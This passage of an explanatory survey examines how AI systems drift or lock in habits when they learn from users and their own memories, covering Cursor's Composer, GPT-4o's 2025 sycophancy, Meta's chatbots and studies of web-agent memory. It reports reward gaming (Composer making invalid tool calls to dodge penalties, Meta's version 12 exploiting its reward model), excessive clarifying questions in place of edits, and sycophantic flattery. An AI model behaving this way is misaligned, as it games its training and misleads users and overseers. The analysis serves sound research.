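Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a valid call risked a negative reward while an invalid one carried no penalty, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on such tasks. Cursor's engineers corrected this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. They don't explain how they discovered the problem.

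In a subtler case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward kept Composer from asking more and more often instead of editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers saw the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

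Neither drift depended on who used Composer first, because any group of users who reacted badly to failed work would have created the same incentive. Correcting the reward also reduced both problems, so they were fast drift rather than lock-in.

Tests before each release can miss gradual drift. A release every five hours means about 144 releases a month. If each checkpoint were 0.2% worse than the last on some measure, the test before each release might not show a significant regression, but the measure would fall by a quarter in a month. Engineers could detect the drift by comparing each candidate with a fixed checkpoint from several weeks earlier as well as with the current one.

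### When users reward flattery

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence that first users can change a model, though it is a well-known warning about them. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. On Tay's website, Microsoft had promised that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In a statement that Ingram (2016) quoted in *Fortune*, the company said that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". However, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) attributes the messages to a coordinated attack on an unnamed vulnerability and doesn't explain how Tay learned. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, an outside analysis, points to a built-in rule that made Tay repeat what users told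 it to, which would have required no learning.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

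Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The Decoder, summarising reporting by *The New York Times*, adds that users returned more often to this version, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

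OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good, and planned an optional early trial in some cases.

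The small test group's approval helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead with the release. It is unknown whether early raters influenced the weights more than later ones, because OpenAI has published no results from retraining with different raters or with the ratings in another order. The old behaviour returned when OpenAI restored the old checkpoint, so the case shows a harmful drift that the company reversed within days.

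*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's social chatbots, helps explain why ratings can reward flattery. It found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. Users also tend to leave a useful clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore undervalues questions, whereas Composer's reward had encouraged too many. Meta's team used predicted ratings to help select training examples, but decided against using them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

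### Old and new data at Meta

Meta's chatbots play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch. Training starts from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, then uses examples from recent conversations and a reward model, a separate network that scores possible replies. Early conversations can therefore influence later versions through stored data and the reward model.

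The reward model learns from pairs of replies that trained annotators have ranked. Its developers retrained it as new batches arrived and kept the old ones. The table shows how often it picked the better reply in ready-made conversations, where guessing would give 50%:

| Reward model trained on | September 2024 batch | December 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to September | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Data up to December | 74.2% | 74.2% |

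The first batch of data predicted later preferences poorly, but training on the later ones didn't erase what the model had learned from the first. Nie and colleagues attribute this lack of forgetting to annotation guidelines that stayed largely the same. A company that often changed its definition of a good reply might see more conflict between old and new data.

In another test, the team used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a trial on live users, the copy trained on newer conversations scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on a measure of how many users engaged. This supports using recent data, but it doesn't test the effect of training order, because the two copies trained on different conversations.

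Too much optimisation can still make a version worse. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had exploited weaknesses in the reward. It now treats a large gap between the two rates as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%.

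Version 12 also overused emojis. The team corrected this over the next three versions by changing its annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. Removing the reward for emojis might not have been enough. In a separate experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on.

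Early habits can persist this way because one version's replies become examples for the next. The team now removes such patterns from the conversations before training. It also limits each character to 3% of the selected conversations so that one popular character's fans don't dominate the data. Meta has not published results from rerunning the whole process with different early conversations, so the lasting effect of its first users remains unmeasured.

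### A habit that outlasted its source

A habit can also spread through a developer's own training examples, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose training rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

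During training, goblins also became more common in samples without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI reused some model outputs as examples for further training, which could reinforce the habit. In March 2026, it retired Nerdy. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

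The original reward came from OpenAI's training rather than users' ratings, but a habit that users had rewarded could spread in the same way. Restoring an old checkpoint would remove the habit from the product but not from the examples that will be used to train the next model. The episode is an example of path dependence across versions, but it doesn't demonstrate lock-in. GPT-5.5's training data still contained the goblins, so the episode doesn't show that the habit would persist through training with a normal amount of evidence against it.

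### A failed lesson on the first night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) comes closest to measuring the influence of the first inputs. The experiments used a Qwen model with 600 million weights that shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A second small model, the reader, judged from each reaction whether the attempt had succeeded. Every night, the shopping model trained on attempts the reader had accepted, along with recent examples from previous nights. Every morning, it took a test scored out of 100. It scored about 13 before any training.

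Twenty runs used such a reader. In seven of them, the first night's training included a failed attempt, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other thirteen runs, one learned nothing and ended at 6, and the other twelve ended at 28 or higher.

Many of the harmful lessons came from polite users. In one example, the model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader counted the thanks as approval. Because these runs had at most six lessons on the first night, a single failure could make up much of that night's training. Such a failure taught the model to stop buying, and almost every later attempt then failed too. In three of the collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failures.

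One collapsed run continued for 60 days, and its score stayed at 0. This is lock-in through a feedback loop: new tasks kept arriving at the normal rate, but the model no longer produced successes to learn from. High early scores didn't last in the same way. Four other runs in that experiment scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but only 9 to 22 after 60 days, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. These runs received about two lessons a day, while runs that trained on every true success received about 20 a day and still scored around 62. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

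The first-night comparison also has a weakness, because chance and the reader's mistakes determined which runs received a failed lesson, so a reader that erred on the first night was probably more likely to err later too. As with heavy priming, researchers would need to give identical copies the same failed lesson on either night 1 or night 10, and keep the reader and the number of other lessons the same, to separate the effect of timing from that of scarce data.

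Even if a model interprets users' reactions perfectly, it can't learn facts from them that the users don't know. In a second benchmark, the model acted as a customer-service agent, and simulated customers couldn't see whether it had made the right changes in the company's database. Many sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrongly. As a result, 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 23% of exam tasks at the start but only 4% after 30 days. In runs that used only true successes for training, the completion rate also fell, to 13%, so mistaken thanks may explain only part of the decline.

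In the shopping runs, an operator could easily have restored the original model by removing the adapter, the small set of extra weights that held all the learning. The operator could also have used the morning exam to reject bad adapters before release. In three of the collapsed runs, the score had already fallen to between 0 and 3 after the first night, but the experiment kept every new adapter regardless of its score.

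## Web agents that write their own lessons, and the order of their tasks

An AI agent can also learn from its successes and failures without training, by writing advice for itself in plain text. Much of the research on this uses web agents, language models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in a browser. Their weights never change, so anything they learn from an early task is in notes that people can read.

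### What the agents write down

Agent Workflow Memory saves routines that worked. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the agent's model extracts a workflow, which is a goal and a few steps towards it. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, such as "{product-name}" for "dry cat food". All the saved workflows for a website then go into the prompt for later tasks on that site.

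*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The method raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.5% to 35.5%. On the map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 or so tasks. Later workflows there built on earlier ones. For example, the agent learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps in a workflow for finding a place's zip code.

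*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method also checks whether each new workflow duplicates an old one. If it discards the new duplicates, as seems likely, it would have a small, built-in form of primacy, because the first version of a routine would stay even when a later version is better.

ReasoningBank stores more general advice and learns from failures as well as successes. After each task, a model writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The system adds them to a retrieval store and never removes any. Before the next task, it searches for the most similar past tasks and puts their items into the system prompt. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported gains of 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points on WebArena with three models. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded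 46.5% of the time when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it learned from failures too.

An early item in such a store has more opportunities to appear in a prompt than a late one, though it has no more influence when it does appear. If tasks arrive in random order, each past task is equally likely to be the closest match to the current one. If each search returns one match, then over 800 tasks the tenth is retrieved about 4.4 times on average and the 400th about 0.7 times. Reinforcement-learning agents draw early transitions from a replay buffer more often than late ones for the same reason.

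### Identical runs with different results

Ye and colleagues, at Salesforce, retested both methods on WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini performed the tasks and wrote the lessons. The researchers told it whether each task had really succeeded, because they found a model's judgements of success too noisy. The judge that Ouyang and colleagues used had been right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks.

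Each experiment was run three times. Repeated fresh runs like these can reveal a feedback loop, because if early accidents compound through the memory, agents with memory should vary more from run to run than agents without it. Agents without memory also vary somewhat, since language models choose their words partly at random.

The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered both methods on 12 groups of tasks. It was more than 50% higher in 11 of those 17. On WebArena's tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

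Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the 24 comparisons aren't independent, because both methods share the same 12 baselines. The two largest increases, 600% and 429%, came from one group of SCUBA tasks where the baseline runs happened to be almost identical. With six runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank still varied more than the baseline in five of six groups. With other models, variation rose about as often as chance would produce, in 7 of 12 comparisons with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

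### The advantage of an easy start

Earlier studies usually gave the agent its tasks in the order of their numbers in the benchmark. Ye and colleagues also tried two shuffled orders. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| Memory and task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, default order | 54.1 | 54.5 |
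| Agent Workflow Memory, first shuffle | 49.1 | 52.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, second shuffle | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| ReasoningBank, first shuffle | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| ReasoningBank, second shuffle | 50.7 | 56.4 |

In WebArena's default order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than an agent with no memory. That could easily be luck (p = 0.23, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 23% of the time). Three more runs brought p down to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points lower than the agent with no memory. On VisualWebArena, however, shuffling didn't hurt it.

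The first shuffle also lowered ReasoningBank's WebArena score with other models, from 40.5% to 37.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 51.0% to 48.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both shuffled scores were lower than the same model's score without memory.

Ye and colleagues point out that the default order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three series of tasks they plotted, the agent without memory succeeded about 75% of the time at first, but less than 40% after about task 150. They suspect the benchmark's writers began with simple tasks. The default order therefore acts as a curriculum, which real users wouldn't provide.

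An easy start could help by limiting how long bad lessons stay in use. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and learns misleading lessons only from the hardest 50. If those tasks come last, each misleading lesson can affect about 25 later tasks on average, compared with about 50 in a random order. Sound lessons from the easy tasks are also available almost from the beginning. On this explanation, the first tasks matter because their lessons are in use for longest, even if no lesson becomes harder to dislodge.

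Besides changing the order of difficulty, shuffling separates similar tasks, which often have neighbouring numbers because WebArena's creators generated several from each template. Some tasks also alter the website, for example by posting to the forum, which could affect later tasks even for an agent with no memory. Running the no-memory agent in the shuffled orders would test for this, but Ye and colleagues give only one set of no-memory results for each benchmark. The losses also varied by site: ReasoningBank's score on the GitLab tasks fell from 59.3% to about 46%, while its score on the forum tasks hardly changed.

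### Advice for a different job

To find out what had gone wrong, Ye and colleagues read some of the lessons that ReasoningBank had stored. Many were sensible in general but useless to this agent. The advice was often to use an API, a direct connection between programs, although the agent could only use a browser. Nobody had told the model that wrote the lessons about this limit. Agents retrieved such advice more and more often as the runs went on. Other lessons were to ask the user for confirmation, but the benchmark had no user to answer, so an agent that followed them could wait until its time ran out.

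Ambiguous tasks produced irrelevant lessons. One request asked for something to alleviate jaw bruxism (teeth grinding). To pass the benchmark task, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice instead. It then stored a lesson about gathering a patient's details before offering medical guidance.

Faulty marking did similar damage. The agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the marking program rejected the answer because it didn't match the expected "0". The agent concluded that it should have looked for purchases under other accounts.

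The map tasks are the clearest example of an early accident that spread. The map site didn't always load properly. One task was to find out whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and multiplied it by about 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. It answered yes, which was correct, so it saved the method as a lesson. On later tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and used the formula again, which produced more lessons about it.

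The formula entered the memory at a different point in each run, apparently by chance, and the earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. This is the study's best evidence of primacy, but some of the effect comes from exposure, because a lesson learned at task 10 can be retrieved in more later tasks than one learned at task 90. Dividing the number of retrievals by the number of remaining tasks would show whether entering early also made the agent more likely to retrieve the formula in each later task.

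### Better lessons and removing bad ones

Ye and colleagues tried three remedies for ReasoningBank. They gave the model that wrote the lessons the benchmark's grade for each task, told it which clicks and keystrokes had failed, and changed its instructions to forbid advice about APIs, outside websites and user confirmation.

Each remedy helped a little. Together, they raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, without lowering it in the default order. Ye and colleagues calculate that this closed 31% of the loss, which is roughly right if the loss is measured from ReasoningBank's own score in the default order. If it is measured from the score of the agent with no memory, the remedies recovered about 44%, but ReasoningBank still scored 2 to 3 points lower than that agent. The researchers couldn't explain the rest of the loss. A company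 could easily copy two of these remedies, but real tasks seldom come with a marking scheme.

A developer can also supply lessons before release, as a warm-up. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes several systems that do this, including WALT, which works out reusable tools from a website's structure. Wang and colleagues used the Mind2Web benchmark to compare workflows prepared from human examples with workflows the agent wrote as it went along. The prepared workflows were slightly better when the examples came from the same websites as the test, with 45.1% of steps correct compared with 43.6%. They were worse on unfamiliar kinds of website, at 32.6% compared with 35.5%. So a warm-up is most useful when the developer can predict what users will ask for.

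An operator can undo everything an agent has learned this way by deleting its memory, but removing only the bad lessons is harder. A search for "haversine" would find the entries that name the formula, but not other lessons the agent drew from tasks where it used the formula. There may also be too many lessons to check by hand, and Ye and colleagues read only some of theirs.

Xiong and Tan (2026), in *EASE*, reversed one change to an agent's memory at a time and compared its performance with and without that change. The agent's changes raised its success rate on household tasks by an average of 2.5 to 3 points, depending on the model. The same test could help identify harmful lessons.

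### Where order mattered less

Xiong and Tan's system, EASE, manages its notes more actively. After each task, a separately trained model called the curator decides whether to add, revise or delete a note. Xiong and Tan gave EASE the same 120 household tasks in six different orders. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent might have to find a mug and heat it. EASE's success rate ranged from 54.2% to 57.5% across the six orders.

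That range is only four tasks out of 120. Xiong and Tan don't report repeated runs in the same order, so the range may only reflect the usual variation between runs. Order might have made so little difference because EASE can revise and delete notes, while ReasoningBank only adds them. However, the curator had also trained on tasks in random order, and the tasks and models differed from those in the Salesforce study. Researchers could isolate the effect of revising and deleting notes by running EASE with those functions switched off.

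In a second experiment, Xiong and Tan copied the agent after 64 tasks and froze the notes in some of the copies. Over the next 70 tasks, copies that kept updating their notes scored 2.4 to 5.9 points higher than those with frozen notes, depending on the model. Later lessons were therefore still useful, so the first 64 tasks had not completely locked the agent in.

Several of the Salesforce researchers also measured order effects in *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026). A small model predicted an agent's next action or what the agent would see next, so that the system could save time by starting on the following step early. The small model kept notes about earlier tasks and its own wrong predictions. On ALFWorld, its predictions were right 38.0% of the time when similar tasks were grouped together, 40.0% in the default order and 42.4% in a shuffled order. Without memory, the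 figure stayed between 15.5% and 16.3%.

These percentages measure correct predictions rather than completed tasks. Li and colleagues recorded the main agent's work once and replayed it in each order, so wrong predictions couldn't change what the agent did next. Their test therefore isolates the effect of order better than the Salesforce test, where an early failure could change how the agent handled every later task.

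Shuffling the tasks helped here. Li and colleagues suggest that a varied set of early tasks puts more useful examples in memory for later retrieval, which is also the reason for a warm-up with varied data. But they tested only one shuffled order for each benchmark, and shuffling didn't help on all of them. On a customer-service benchmark, accuracy with the full memory was lower when the tasks were shuffled (17.6%) than in the default order (19.9%).

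Across these studies, neither a shuffled order nor the default one is always better. The default order in WebArena starts with easy tasks, while grouping tasks by type in ALFWorld makes the early ones too similar. A method's score in one order is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another. The same is true when agents learn through training. In *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the methods they compared with their own consistently beat the original model across different training orders.

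### When the latest lesson replaces older ones

Some agents rewrite their notes after each task instead of adding to them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Past Is Prologue* that each rewrite mainly suits the task the agent has just finished, so it can delete useful advice or add a rule that is too specific. They tested memories from different points in a series of tasks and found that later ones weren't always better.

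Their remedy, Janus, is a controller that can reject memory updates. It converts the memory's text into a list of numbers, so that each rewrite becomes a movement in some direction, and keeps an exponential average of past directions. If a new rewrite's direction is more than 90 degrees from that average, Janus tests the old and new memories on up to 25 earlier tasks and keeps the better one. Twelve of these represent everything the agent has seen, eight are tasks where an earlier memory change altered the result, and five are recent.

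Janus raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points across two language models and two ways of updating memory. In one test, on difficult science questions, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.5%. Checking updates at random moments, about as often as Janus did, raised accuracy to 77.4%, so about half the gain came from checking updates at all and half from choosing when to check.

These gains show that some updates did harm, but not that recency was the cause, because Janus would also reject an update that was simply wrong. Researchers could test for recency by comparing how well the final memory works on tasks like the earliest ones and on tasks like the latest. Janus may also introduce its own bias towards the past. Most of its test tasks are old, so it might reject a change that suits a new kind of user.

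### Swapping the first and last tasks

Shuffling the tasks can show that order matters, but not whether early tasks matter more than late ones, because it changes both ends of the series. To tell primacy from recency, researchers would need to swap the early and late blocks of tasks, then stop learning and test every agent on the same new tasks. None of the order tests by Ye and colleagues, Xiong and Tan, or Li and colleagues includes such a swap.

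The Salesforce scores are averages over the whole series of tasks, so a bad lesson from task 10 lowers the score more than the same lesson from task 700, even if the agent is equally likely to follow either. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the final memories on new tasks.

In a store like ReasoningBank's, swapping the blocks of tasks would also show how much the agent's early lessons influence its later ones. If the agent wrote the same lessons whichever block came first, the store would end up with the same contents, just as shuffling a finished record of draws from Pólya's urn leaves the urn's final contents unchanged. Any lasting difference beyond ordinary variation would have to come from early lessons changing how the agent handled later tasks. In Agent Workflow Memory, the duplicate check could produce a difference even if early lessons had no such effect.

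A simpler experiment would plant one faulty lesson, such as the haversine method, at task 10 in some runs and at task 400 in others, then count how often the agent uses it over the next 100 tasks. Those 100 tasks would be the same in every run, so that only the age of the memory at planting differs. Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on each run through WebArena without memory and expected memory to add little to the cost, so 20 full runs would cost about $500.

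## Agents that copy from their own past work

An agent can also store its finished work instead of a lesson about it. When someone asks for new code, the agent looks up similar past requests and gives its language model the old code as an example. It finds these requests by converting the text of each task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetching the records whose numbers are closest to those of the new task.

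Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that work this way. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, following four past examples each time. The second plans a car's path over the next few seconds, following one example. The third identifies the type of attack in network traffic, following three examples.

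The more similar the retrieved tasks were to the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. This correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the paths in the driving agent's retrieved records with correct ones, changing nothing else, and the agent immediately did better. Its plans therefore depended on the contents of the old records, including their mistakes.

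### From one wrong record to several

Suppose a clinician asks the health-records agent how many patients received a certain drug last year. The agent writes code that counts prescriptions rather than patients, so it counts some patients twice, and the system stores the code. When someone asks the same question about a second drug, the agent retrieves the faulty record as one of its four examples. If it copies that record, the store will hold two records with the same fault, and the agent will probably retrieve both when asked about a third drug. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. Attackers can also plant false records, and *When Evidence Changes* (2026) lists several studies of this problem.

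If the agent always copied one of its examples exactly and stored the result, wrong records would behave much like one colour of ball in Pólya's urn. On average, an early error would keep its share of the store as the store grew. Real agents also correct some old mistakes and make new ones, so the share can rise or fall, depending largely on which results the system stores.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for this choice. Each agent started with 100 records (180 for driving) based on training data with known answers. The automatic filter asked a language model whether the new work was good, though for the health agent it checked only whether the model considered the task finished. The strict filter stood in for a human expert by comparing the work with the known answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks done correctly:

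| What the store keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that passes the automatic filter | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that passes the strict filter | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The health-records and driving agents started with sound records, but they still did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. By the end, those first records made up only 4% of the health agent's store and 8% of the driving agent's. An early record is retrieved more often in total than a late one, as in ReasoningBank, but a later record displaces it whenever the later one resembles the task more closely, even if the later one is wrong.

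The driving agent's results also diverged over time. With the strict filter, it gradually caught up with the version that saw only correct paths, but it fell further behind when it stored everything or used the automatic filter.

Task order seems to have mattered less than the filter. Xiong and colleagues sorted the health and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group after another. With strict filtering, the agents generally performed about as well as they had with the tasks in their original order.

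### Noise in the first records

Xiong and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to an experiment on early inputs. They added random errors to the driving agent's initial paths, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. But the store of records was fixed, so the test shows only that bad examples do harm while the agent has no others. Errors spreading between records can't explain the drop, because the agent added no records. The drop may only reflect a running average settling after chance early successes.

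Researchers could test whether the effects of a bad start last by growing two stores under the strict filter, one from clean first records and one from noisy ones, and comparing how well the agents eventually perform.

*MemDoctor* (2026) gives some reason to expect that good later records would help. In its experiments, 80% of the wrong values put into an agent's memory during a dialogue were still there at the end. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence for the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or saved images supported that answer.

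### Deleting records that did badly

Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of removing records. One deletes those that the agent has hardly retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. The other waits until the agent has retrieved a record at least five times, then deletes it if the agent did badly on those tasks on average. Both need a filter to decide what enters the store, and the second uses the same filter to judge results. These are the percentages of tasks done correctly:

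| Records deleted | Health, strict filter | Driving, strict filter | Health, automatic filter | Driving, automatic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0 | 50.9 | 30.3 | 36.4 |
| Poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Both kinds | 42.9 | 49.8 | 29.5 | 35.6 |

Deleting rarely retrieved records hardly affected success, but under the strict filter it cut the health agent's store from 1,012 records to 302. Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge was reliable. It raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% under the strict filter but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% under the automatic filter, which sometimes removed good examples.

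The health agent also did well with a store capped at its original 100 records. This store kept receiving new work that had passed a check, unlike a fixed-size store that only copies itself.

Judging records by their results is slow, because a wrong record can mislead the agent five times before the rule removes it. If the filter accepts any of the resulting work, the store will by then hold new records with the same fault, and each of them must also fail several times before the rule removes it.

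### Faulty rules that come back

Errors are harder to trace when an agent also derives general rules from its records. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe deriving such rules as the third stage in the development of agent memory, after storing raw records and correcting them.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule can return after someone deletes it. Suppose a household agent has a rule to search every cupboard before opening the fridge. It follows the rule while looking for an egg and eventually succeeds, so its record shows a long search followed by success. A model that later derives rules from successful runs may derive a new rule to search the cupboards first. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the record or remove the new rule.

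Wang and colleagues break the spread of faulty rules into three probabilities, which multiply. If 30% of attempts to derive a rule draw on runs that used a faulty rule, half of those attempts produce another faulty rule, and the system stores 80% of the faulty rules produced, then 12% of all attempts add a faulty rule in this way. Deleting the original rule stops new runs from using it, but the old runs stay available, so the share of attempts that draw on such runs may fall only slowly.

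To look for this in practice, the researchers compared success rates on tasks where agents had retrieved a given rule with those on tasks where they had not. They flagged the rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower with it. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld's household tasks.

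Difficult tasks could produce this association without any inheritance. Agents fail more often on difficult tasks, so rules retrieved for those tasks and new rules derived from those tasks would both tend to get flags. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many rules each group contained, so the 55-point difference might be based on only a few rules.

### Advice that lasts for one task

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the raw records and their outcomes but no rules. Before each task, the system can either show the agent similar records unchanged or have a model turn them into advice for that task. The advice can describe actions worth imitating, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. After the task, the system stores the new run and throws the advice away.

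To choose among these four methods, the system looks up to ten similar past tasks and gives each method a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln n / m)

Here n is the number of similar tasks found and m is how many of them used the method. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the method needed an extra call to the model. The second term is an exploration bonus. With ten similar tasks, a method used in two gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used in four gets 0.38, so an unlucky start is less likely to rule a method out for good. The system also rotates through the methods for three warm-up rounds, and afterwards picks one at random 10% of the time.

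Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then tested the agents on new tasks with their memory frozen. They used ALFWorld, an online shop called WebShop and a set of simulated science experiments called ScienceWorld. Averaged over the three, their success rates were:

| Model | Stored rules | Raw records | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.0 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
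| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The two exceptions were both with Google's Gemma. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which agents write reflections on their attempts, scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence scored 97.3%. On ScienceWorld, storing both rules and raw records scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

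A more direct test of discarding advice used the same system but stored the advice for later tasks. On ALFWorld, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen. On WebShop, it fell by 12.3 points with Llama and 6.7 points with Qwen. Storing advice lowered success in all four cases, but not necessarily because errors reproduced, since advice written for one task may be wrong for the next.

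Deleting weak rules worked less well than not storing them. AutoRefine deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-tested rules every two rounds. In six comparisons using Llama and Qwen, it did better than plain rule storage in one, equally well in one and worse in four. But it also retrieves and writes rules differently, so deletion may not be the cause of the worse results.

Discarding advice doesn't break the loop completely, because the raw records still contain what the agent did while following it. It also removes good advice.

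### Starting with checked records

A developer can seed a retrieval store before release with records that people have checked. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) started each store with 4 to 18 examples written by people, then added only the agent's successful runs. Adding these runs raised success from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on a game about combining elements, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the training tasks. The researchers didn't compare different starting examples, so these results don't show how much the choice matters.

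Stores with the same seed also produced noticeably different results when Sarukkai and colleagues ran five of them on identical database tasks. They attribute this to chance differences in the first runs, which grew because an early record can steer many later ones towards the same approach. By the end, the reported variation in success was only about one percentage point, so the lasting effect on performance was small.

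They used this drift to improve the stores. After 10 tasks, and each time the number of tasks doubled, they replaced the worst of five stores with a copy of the best. For each training task, they also selected from all five stores the successful record that had the best results when agents retrieved it. Some successful runs contained bad decisions, which made them poor examples. With both methods, the agent reached 93% on ALFWorld after 3,500 training tasks.

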